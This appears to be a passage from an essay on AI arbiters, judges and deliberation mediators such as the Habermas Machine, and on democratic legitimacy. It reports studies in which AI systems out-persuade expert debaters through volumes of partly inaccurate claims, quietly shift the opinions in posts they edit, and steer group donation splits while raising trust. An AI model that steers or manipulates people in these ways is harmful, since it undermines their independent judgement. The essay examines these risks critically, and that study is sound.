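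Someone who saw only the final vote would probably take 94 per cent as strong evidence. Okawa found that more randomness or a mixture of models made a biased consensus less likely. A hospital that wanted several opinions could also collect them separately, without discussion.

### Judges who follow the rules

Courts seem a more promising place for AI verdicts, because the law supplies premises that the parties did not choose but must accept. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but professional judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. None of the instructions Posner and Saran tried made the model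 behave more like the judges.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner discussed this and later experiments. One experiment involved a complicated question about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The AI models applied the rules consistently and made no errors, while human judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors.

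Whether this makes the models better judges depends on what judges are for. People who think sympathy should play no part in an appeal will prefer the model, while those who think rules produce injustice unless a judge can bend them will prefer the human. Posner leans towards the human, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, and that models learn from published opinions, which leave out some of what influences judges. In this experiment, that omission may have made the model follow the law more closely than the judges who wrote the opinions.

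Some judges already consult language models about what words mean. Posner cites a federal appellate judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Supporters think this practice could make rulings more objective by replacing a judge's sense of ordinary language with evidence. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that this promise is false. Oh and Demberg's results give one reason for doubt, since a judge who can change the model's answer by rewording the question still has to choose which wording to use.

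Private arbitration has gone further than the courts. In November 2025 the AAA-ICDR (2025), a large American arbitration organisation, made an AI arbitrator available for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. According to the AAA-ICDR's earlier announcement, it trained the system on the reasoning of human arbitrators in past construction cases. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator* explains that both parties must opt in, and that a human arbitrator reviews, edits and signs the award that the system drafts.

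That human signature may prove legally important. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI, and the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the text contains no obvious errors.

A building contract records what each side promised, so an arbitrator can usually start from premises that both sides have agreed to. Emma and Fred have no such document for their dispute about charity.

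### An instruction that leaned one way

On political questions, people on each side also want to know that the arbiter is neutral. A feature on the social network X lets readers ask its AI model, Grok, to explain a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the feature from instructions that X had published and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Each run produced three statements of context, 1,170 in all, and another language model classified them by the side they supported.

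For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the statements supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. After allowing for repeated runs on the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95 per cent interval from 9 to 38.

There may have been more supporting context to find for one set of posts than for the other. To look for the cause of the bias, Tsirtsis and colleagues removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only one significantly affected the bias, an instruction to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid to offend). Without it, neither Grok's tendency to support pro-life posts nor its tendency to oppose pro-choice ones was statistically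 significant. The guideline does not mention abortion. Grok may have treated the pro-choice position as mainstream, but the audit did not test that.

The researchers also asked nine language models to improve people's posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, and models from different developers mostly shifted them in the same direction. Google's Gemma pushed posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. A model's stated opinion on a topic only moderately predicted how it edited posts (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to edit posts against it. Asking an AI mediator for its views therefore doesn't reliably show which way it will shift a draft.

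### How a small lean spreads

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what happens when such edits reach a whole network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's new opinion is a mixture of their original one, with weight λ, and the average of the opinions they see around them, with weight 1 − λ. The AI system changes what they see. It turns an opinion x into

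m × x + (1 − m) × ν,

where ν is the opinion the system leaves unchanged, its "neutral point", and m is how much of the original opinion survives.

Take a population with an average opinion of 0.4 and a system that keeps 90 per cent of each opinion and pulls the rest towards a neutral point of 0.6. A single edit raises the average by 0.02, which hardly anyone would notice. But edited opinions influence people, who then express opinions that the system edits again. If everyone is equally stubborn and people influence each other equally, the eventual shift is the effect of a single edit multiplied by

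(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

When λ is 0.3, this is about 1.9, and the average ends up at 0.44. When λ is 0.1, it is about 4.7, and the average reaches 0.49. In simulations on part of the Twitter network where 60 per cent of users let a model edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias.

Nobody has observed this in real people, who may notice the edits, argue back or leave. But the model shows why a lean too small to matter in one person's post could still matter across a platform.

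### Can anything be neutral?

Developers measure political bias in their own models. In late 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as two requests to argue for rival policies, and grades whether the answers are equally helpful. OpenAI also published a test, which words questions on the same topics with different political slants and checks for answers that present political opinions as the model's own or cover only one side. Both companies used language models as graders, which makes large tests possible, but a grader could miss a bias it shares with the model being tested.

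These tests measure whether a model treats two sides alike, so somebody has to decide which two sides to compare. Most people would not want a model to argue with equal enthusiasm for and against the existence of gravity, and people often disagree about whether a political question has two sides that deserve equal treatment. A model can also pass a test of its written arguments and still slant the posts it edits, as the results on atheism suggest.

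Tsirtsis and colleagues' formula helps show why complete neutrality is hard to achieve. A system that changes people's opinions pulls them towards some neutral point. The average opinion stays the same only if that point is already the population's average, so a system that was neutral in this sense in one country would be biased in another. Even a system that preserved the average would pull everyone towards the middle, which favours moderates. A system could avoid this only by changing no one's opinion, which would leave the dispute unresolved. Refusing to answer has the same drawback as a bias towards inaction. Jiang and colleagues concede that absolute neutrality about values may not be possible even for a system that learns from the public's judgements, because researchers choose which judgements to collect.

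This argument is sound, but readers can easily conclude too much from it. A football referee can be neutral between the teams without being neutral about the rules of football. The Grok audit found a lean, traced it to one sentence, and could no longer detect it once the sentence was gone. An arbiter's designers could publish its instructions, as X did, and let people on each side run similar tests.

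### Winning the argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that arguing with an AI arbiter offers much protection to a party who distrusts it. The study included four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

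The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI and a record of how well each of their conversations had worked, but they still raised agreement by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

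The AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages as short and as slow as a debater's. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at spotting false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes earlier research by Hackenburg and others in which the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

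When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a council votes at the end of the meeting, when the effect is near its peak.

These systems were instructed to persuade, and an arbiter need not be. Still, an arbiter that explains its verdicts is arguing for them, and the experiments suggest that it could persuade many people to accept a verdict whether or not it was right. The parties' agreement would therefore be weak evidence that the verdict was right. Leibniz expected a doubter to check the working line by line, but few people can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. Limiting the length of the arbiter's explanations might help, since a length limit removed the AI's advantage over the debaters. Giving each party an AI advocate might also help, although two sets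 of claims are harder to check than one.

### Taking a machine's word for it

Even if a system had passed every available test, would it be sensible for the student whose friend cheated to follow its recommendation on trust alone? Philosophers discuss this as the problem of moral testimony. Nobody minds if she takes the system's word for the date of the exam, but many people feel there is something wrong if she believes, only because she was told so, that she ought to report her friend.

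One explanation is that testimony can pass on a conclusion without an understanding of it. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that morality requires people to grasp why an act is right, which includes being able to explain why and to work out what would follow if the case were different. If the student reports her friend on the system's advice, she may do the right thing, but she will be no better prepared to decide what to do when a colleague falsifies his expenses. The only reason she can give her friend is that the system advised it.

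Another explanation appeals to autonomy. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that responsible people may learn about their duties from others only as mathematicians learn from one another, by hearing arguments and seeing for themselves that they are valid. On this view, someone who simply obeys has handed over a decision for which they remain responsible.

Mathematicians constantly rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read, so Wolff's comparison supports him less than it seems to. Deferring also seems plainly right in some cases. The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man in a housing cooperative who cannot see what the women there find sexist about some of the applicants. He has good reason to think they notice things he misses, and waiting until he understands would mean more bad housemates. The philosopher David Enoch adds that when other people will suffer from a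 mistake, someone who insists on their own judgement exposes those people to greater risk for the sake of their own moral achievement. If a doctor knows that a colleague judges such cases better, the patient is entitled to the colleague's judgement.

These replies depend on having reason to think the adviser is more reliable. The man in the cooperative can see that the women have experience he lacks, and he may later discover that they were right about somebody. The tests described so far give the student good reason to trust a language model on some points, such as remembering a consideration she has forgotten or applying a stated rule correctly. They give her much weaker reason to trust it to weigh loyalty against fairness. The available evidence there is that readers like its advice and that some models changed their answer with the wording.

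She can ask the system for its reasons and weigh them herself instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. Posner worries that those reasons may not have produced the verdict. That matters for whether she should trust the system, but much less for whether she should accept the argument, since a good argument for reporting her friend is good whatever produced it. She would also be wise to ask for the best case on the other side, phrase her question both ways, and wait a day before deciding.

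## Why should people who disagree accept a result reached by a machine?

Unlike the student whose friend cheated, who can ignore a machine's advice, a resident has to live with a bypass her town builds beside her house. Suppose one such resident, Laura, accepts the forecasts but opposed the road because she thinks the old wood matters more than the traffic. The town can force her to put up with the road without giving her a reason to accept the decision. A procedure has legitimacy if it gives people like Laura a reason to accept a decision they still think is wrong.

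Hobbes argued that people who disagree should accept an arbitrator's decision because they may otherwise fight. But that argument would justify obeying almost any procedure that keeps the peace, fair or not. Theorists of democracy have looked for a more demanding justification.

### Reasons the losers can weigh

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion free of coercion and decided only by the better argument. No real parliament meets this condition, and most decisions end in a vote. Habermas therefore treated a majority decision as a pause in a continuing argument. The minority can accept it for now because the majority had to give reasons, and because the minority may still persuade the majority to change it.

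The American philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, used a similar idea in his account of democratic institutions. In a passage that Peter quotes in *Deliberative Democracy*, he describes citizens who regard their institutions as legitimate to the extent that they provide a framework for free public deliberation. These citizens meet as equals and look for reasons they can all accept, and if they find none, they vote.

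On this view, the council owes Laura reasons that she could weigh as an equal. Fewer injuries on the high street would be one, but the mayor's friendship with the contractor would not. She may find the reason too weak, but she had a chance to answer it, and her answer might have changed the result. (The chance to reopen the question later is worth less to her, since nobody can put back a felled wood.)

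### A tendency to decide well

The council could treat everyone fairly by tossing a coin to decide between building the road and leaving the wood alone, but few people would think this gave Laura much of a duty to accept the result. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher David Estlund argues that democracy is valuable partly because it applies intelligence to the question of what to do. On his account, a decision binds people when it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance, and better than any alternative that one could justify to all reasonable points of view. Because the procedure only has to tend to do better, Laura can have a duty to accept a mistaken decision, much as people should respect a jury's mistaken verdict after a proper trial.

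This seems to invite rule by experts. Estlund replies that knowing better does not by itself give anyone authority, because reasonable people can reject any particular list of experts. Trejo Mathys quotes him on how difficult it is to let truth guide politics without privileging supposed experts.

An AI arbiter would have to pass both parts of Estlund's test. Its makers could show that it forecasts traffic better than the council does, but they would find it much harder to show that it weighs woods against traffic better than chance, since Laura and her neighbours dispute what a good result would be. Even an excellent record might not satisfy people who reasonably object to letting a company's product decide such questions.

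Condorcet's jury theorem is the best-known argument that ordinary voters can do better than chance. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, the figure is about 98 per cent. But if all 101 follow the same AI adviser, and the adviser is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 per cent of the time. A mediator whose draft everybody reads could cause a milder version of this problem, even if each person votes freely. Estlund does not rest his case on the theorem, whose assumptions seldom hold.

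In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Peter (2008) argues that a decision is legitimate if the process was fair both politically and in how people gained and shared knowledge. Her account uses no independent standard for a good outcome. That suits disputes about values, where the parties have no agreed answer to check the result against, but it also means a machine's good results could not make up for an unfair process.

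### Conflict as a normal condition

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects Habermas and Cohen's hope of reasoned agreement. She argues that every consensus leaves somebody out and reflects who held power when people reached it. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who go on fighting under common rules. If the main parties all agree, people with a grievance lose their legitimate outlet and may turn to extremists. Mouffe would tell Laura to organise, campaign and try to win next time. A statement that "the town" has found a balance between growth and nature would make Laura's opposition look like a misunderstanding.

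The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that language models could help find where people agree, but that politics also involves organised factions competing for power, which deliberative theories tend to leave out.

In an extract in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen writes that gross inequalities of power destroy confidence that reasoning will decide anything. He adds that parties who can walk away are unlikely to accept the discipline of joint reasoning, such as firms that can move their investment elsewhere when workers want to discuss labour standards. Uber's conduct after the Taiwanese consultation fits his warning, and better software for finding agreement would not have given the taxi drivers more power over the company.

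### Is agreement the right target?

Palomo Hernández gives the fullest criticism of the Habermas Machine in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a 2025 conference paper. He argues that its designers misread Habermas, the philosopher they named it after. Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable" and insisted that every result stay open to challenge. The machine counts as a success only if it produces a text that people endorse, so it would fail if a group deliberated well and discovered that its differences were irreconcilable.

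Tessler and colleagues answer in their 2026 defence that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They cite Mouffe in support of identifying differences that the group recognises as legitimate. Such a text could set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. This is a good reply about what a mediator could do, but the existing program selects the draft it predicts members will rank highest, so it would select an honest account of a deadlock only if it predicted that members would prefer that account to a compromise.

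Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants did not control the agenda. The designers wrote sample questions, and a language model generated the rest from them. He notes that one of these samples was whether horoscopes are good for people, and suggests they might have added one about regulating large technology companies. But he concedes that generating questions is not strictly part of the machine. A council could bring its own question about the bypass, or let residents choose one.

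His claim that the designers' idea of fairness is utilitarian is less persuasive. One setting of the Habermas Machine's 2022 forerunner averaged predicted scores, which fits his claim, but the Habermas Machine itself combines rankings.

### One person at a time

Participants do all their writing and ranking in private, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Palomo Hernández compares the process to a factory's division of labour, in which people supply raw material and quality control while the machine does the interesting part. He concludes that when participants change their minds, it cannot be because they exchanged arguments.

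That conclusion goes too far. The statement about speed limits rejected one participant's position but repeated some of her reasons, so the other members did encounter her arguments, though in the machine's words. Tessler and colleagues add that when people are kept apart, someone with an unpopular opinion can state it anonymously and without facing disapproval.

The private procedure also lacks the replies to objections that Cohen's account requires. If Laura tells a neighbour that the forecast ignores the wood, the neighbour must reply or visibly fail to, but if she writes this in a critique, she gets back a revised statement that may leave out her point without explanation. Separating people is a design choice, and using AI does not require it. In a study by Gelauff and others, cited in the 2026 defence, people talked to each other on a Stanford platform with an automated moderator. They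 rated their discussions about as highly as people with human moderators did, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but doubts that a machine that generates consensus produces the right sort of agreement. Volpe compares the machine with Habermas's theory and raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusiveness and the kind of rationality behind it.

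The first problem is clearer in light of Habermas's own distinction between a reasoned consensus, in which the same reasons convince everybody, and a compromise, in which each party has its own reasons. If Emma and Fred both endorse giving half their holiday money to charity, Emma because half is better than nothing and Fred because he is tired of arguing, they have reached only a compromise. Habermas accepted compromises reached by fair bargaining where interests conflict, but he expected moral questions to be settled by reasons that everyone could share.

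The best reply is that this asks too much of people who disagree deeply. Rawls thought that a stable society could rest on an "overlapping consensus", in which people endorse the same principles for different moral reasons. A Catholic and an atheist can both support religious freedom without agreeing about God. But Rawls required each person to have a moral reason, not merely to give in for the sake of peace, so Fred's weary endorsement would fail his test too. A mediator could ask people why they endorse a text and publish their answers beside it.

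The problem of inclusiveness is harder to fix with better software. Habermas's test covers everyone a rule affects, but a machine that combines five people's opinions leaves out everyone else affected.

### What the experiments left unmeasured

In a CACM commentary, Henrik Skaug Sætra criticizes the Habermas Machine experiments for measuring endorsement and agreement but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand each other. He thinks much of the value of deliberation comes from the friction that the machine removes, because disagreement and emotion show people what lies behind their opponents' views. Without such measurements, we can't tell whether the machine reduced tension between people or only produced wording that hid it.

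Tessler and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail if the people who must carry it out don't trust each other. They also point to surveys from the original experiments, in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers don't show what participants thought of one another.

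This matters more for neighbours who need to get on in the same village after a bypass opens than for members of a national assembly on prison policy, who may never meet again. Tessler and colleagues argue that the benefits of a face-to-face meeting to the people in the room have to be weighed against the disadvantage to the far larger number it leaves out.

### Trusting the process for the wrong reason

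Laura might accept a machine's statement because she thinks computers have no opinions. MINT reports this worry from Cohen and Kugelberg's 2025 letter. Somebody picked the voting rule and tuned the model. If Laura doesn't know that, her acceptance rests on a false belief, and she might change her mind if she found out.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from an experiment at Google DeepMind, in which 879 people divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Each group of three considered three of the charities. Members stated how they would split the money, discussed it by text for five minutes and then gave their final splits. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over the real donations. The first study compared three language models as facilitators, and the second compared two styles of facilitation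 with no facilitation.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement in either study, though the second was large enough to detect small effects. Participants still preferred having one, mainly because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally. The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, or $5.50 of every $100, and participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where this steering occurred.

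This is close to what Cohen and Kugelberg feared, though it doesn't show that the steering caused the trust. Parisi and colleagues did not plan the analysis of individual charities in advance. They also had no human facilitators for comparison, and a persuasive human chair might shift the money even more.

The 2026 defence responds by proposing to make the workings visible. Participants could see the model's predictions of how they would rank each draft and correct any that are wrong. Organisers could explain the voting rule beforehand and publish which draft would have won under other rules. Researchers could test the worry directly by giving half the groups a full account of the design choices and checking whether those groups endorse the results less.

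### People who were not in the room

The philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that being deliberative and being democratic are different properties, and that someone who supports both may have to choose between them. A small, well-informed panel is very deliberative, but most citizens have no part in it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues against expecting citizens to defer blindly to decisions they have no control over, whether experts or a randomly chosen assembly make them.

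After discussions in the online assembly that used the Habermas Machine, its members, a cross-section of the British public, were more in favour of reducing the number of people in prison. Someone who did not take part might defer to them because they are people like her, but their views now differ from the public's because of discussions she has not had. If she still thinks prisons should hold more people, she learns from the result that others changed their minds, but not why she should change hers.

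Lafont would keep such assemblies, but have them alert the public to neglected arguments and challenge a majority that has not thought hard enough, rather than decide on everyone's behalf. An AI mediator could do the same if it published its participants' reasons along with the statement. Its defenders also have a more ambitious reply, which is to include everyone in the deliberation.

### Fishkin's trilemma

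Fishkin, who developed the Deliberative Poll, argues that democratic reformers want three things that are hard to combine: participation by as many people as possible, an equal voice for each, and real deliberation. A general election offers participation and equality, but most voters never discuss the issues carefully. Anyone can join an online forum and argue, but organised groups can dominate it. In a Deliberative Poll, participants have an equal voice and discuss the issues seriously, but only a few hundred people take part.

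In their 2026 defence, Tessler and colleagues begin with a case where people achieved a good deal of all three. The American rules for allocating donor kidneys drew complaints, including that they treated older patients unfairly. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over the rules through many rounds of public consultation. After 20 years, they settled on a formula that weighs ten variables, which doctors and patients' groups widely praised. The case for AI mediation is largely that it might achieve something similar soon enough to be useful.

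The defence on grounds of equality involves checking each stage of the machine's simulated election for unfairness. The counting stage is the easiest to inspect because anyone can read the voting rule. A group could also choose a rule that gives minorities more weight. The predictions are harder to check. Language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. If the model misjudges Laura's rankings more often than her neighbour's, her vote counts for less in practice, even though the same rule applies to both. Even a fair election would fail the minority if all 16 drafts were versions of the majority's opinion. The original system excluded exact duplicates but had no other mechanism to make the drafts diverse.

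To let many people participate, Tessler and colleagues suggest combining opinions in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would produce a statement for each table, merge these ten at a time, and then merge the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, whereas it would be hard to check whether a single summary of 1,000 opinions contains invented ones.

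Layers bring back a familiar problem with voting rules, in which a minority view can win. If each table, each cluster and the final stage followed the majority, a view with six supporters at each of six tables, in each of six clusters, would win with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 supporters out of 1,000. Random seating makes such an extreme case very unlikely, and compromise texts would soften the effect. But random seating also leaves most small minorities outnumbered at nearly every table, so an objection left out of every table's statement would never reach the next level. Tessler and colleagues say the layered method still needs testing.

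Layers would not save the participants time either. If 1,000 residents each spent 15 minutes on a single question, they would spend 250 hours in total.

The defence proposes using AI systems to improve the deliberation itself, by answering factual questions during a discussion or helping inarticulate people express their views beforehand. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system that improves people's opinions before combining them could easily silence a minority or lead everyone to a conclusion chosen in advance.

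They also set conditions. A mediator's statements should be proposals that people can amend or reject, not binding policy. People should monitor the system and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. In a negotiation, the parties should agree beforehand to use it. Researchers need to find out how participants could manipulate it by misstating their opinions, which the current design assumes they won't do. It is also undecided who should train and run such a system, and whether people would take part in good faith once a real policy was at stake.

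These conditions meet several of the critics' objections, partly by giving up the aim that worried them most. A machine that only makes proposals doesn't need much authority over Laura, because the council that adopts the proposal has to justify it to her. But the claim that AI can ease the trilemma depends on what counts as deliberation. Thousands of people can each write an opinion and criticise a draft. It is much harder to give that many people a chance to argue with someone who answers back, and the critics think this exchange is what makes a result binding.

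### Courts, mediators and ballot boxes

Few existing institutions would pass the critics' tests. A voter acts alone, gives no reasons and chooses among options that other people wrote. Human mediators also often separate the parties. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators kept the leaders of Egypt and Israel apart for most of the 13 days and carried drafts between them. In court, the two sides do not persuade each other, and neither is the judge's equal. Palomo Hernández admits that many of his criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation, but thinks AI makes the problems worse.

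Isolation alone can't make a result illegitimate, unless every secret ballot is illegitimate too. Elections, courts and negotiations get much of their legitimacy from what happens before and after the isolated decision. Parties and newspapers argue for weeks before people vote, and the losers can campaign again. A judge publishes reasons, a higher court can overturn the ruling, and a legislature can change the law. The agreement at Camp David had no force until both leaders signed it.

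An AI mediator could work in a similar setting, drafting a statement for a citizens' assembly to debate in person before a council votes. But part of its work would be harder to check than an election or a court judgment. Officials can recount ballots in front of both candidates, and anyone can read a judgment and look for errors in its reasoning. The Habermas Machine's participants vote on the drafts they see, and others can recount those votes. However, a model selects those drafts by predicting how participants would vote, and recounting the predicted votes would only repeat any mistakes in the predictions.

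### Who would take part?

People may reject a procedure that deserves their acceptance. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested how a representative sample of 1,850 German adults responded to the idea of AI-run deliberation. Each person read about six tasks in organising an online discussion, such as selecting participants, summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by people.

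When people did the task, 47.4 per cent of answers showed an interest in taking part, against 40.0 per cent when AI did it. The share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent. Both drops were about 0.3 points on the seven-point scales, which is modest but statistically very clear. People were especially wary of having AI summarise contributions, map arguments and combine opinions, the tasks for which researchers consider it most promising. They rated AI about the same as people at checking facts.

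The researchers asked people who had at least once shown no interest in an AI-run format to explain why, and a language model sorted their answers. Distrust or fear of AI accounted for 45 per cent of the answers, and a preference for dealing with people accounted for 13 per cent.

These results seem to conflict with the Habermas Machine experiments, whose participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's. But those participants had already agreed to take part, for pay, and had read the statements, whereas the Germans were judging a description. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might win people over, but point out that most people would have to decide whether to take part before they had any experience. Attitudes may also have changed since the survey in February 2025, as many more people now use AI.

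People were less reluctant if they saw more benefits in AI or thought it could develop human traits such as a sense of humour, and more reluctant if they saw greater risks. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived risk increased the drop in willingness by 0.13. Attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference. An AI-run assembly could therefore match the population in age, sex and education and still contain too few people who distrust AI. That might hardly matter for a decision about the bypass, but if the question were whether the town should let AI systems make its decisions, the assembly would be short of the people most likely to object.
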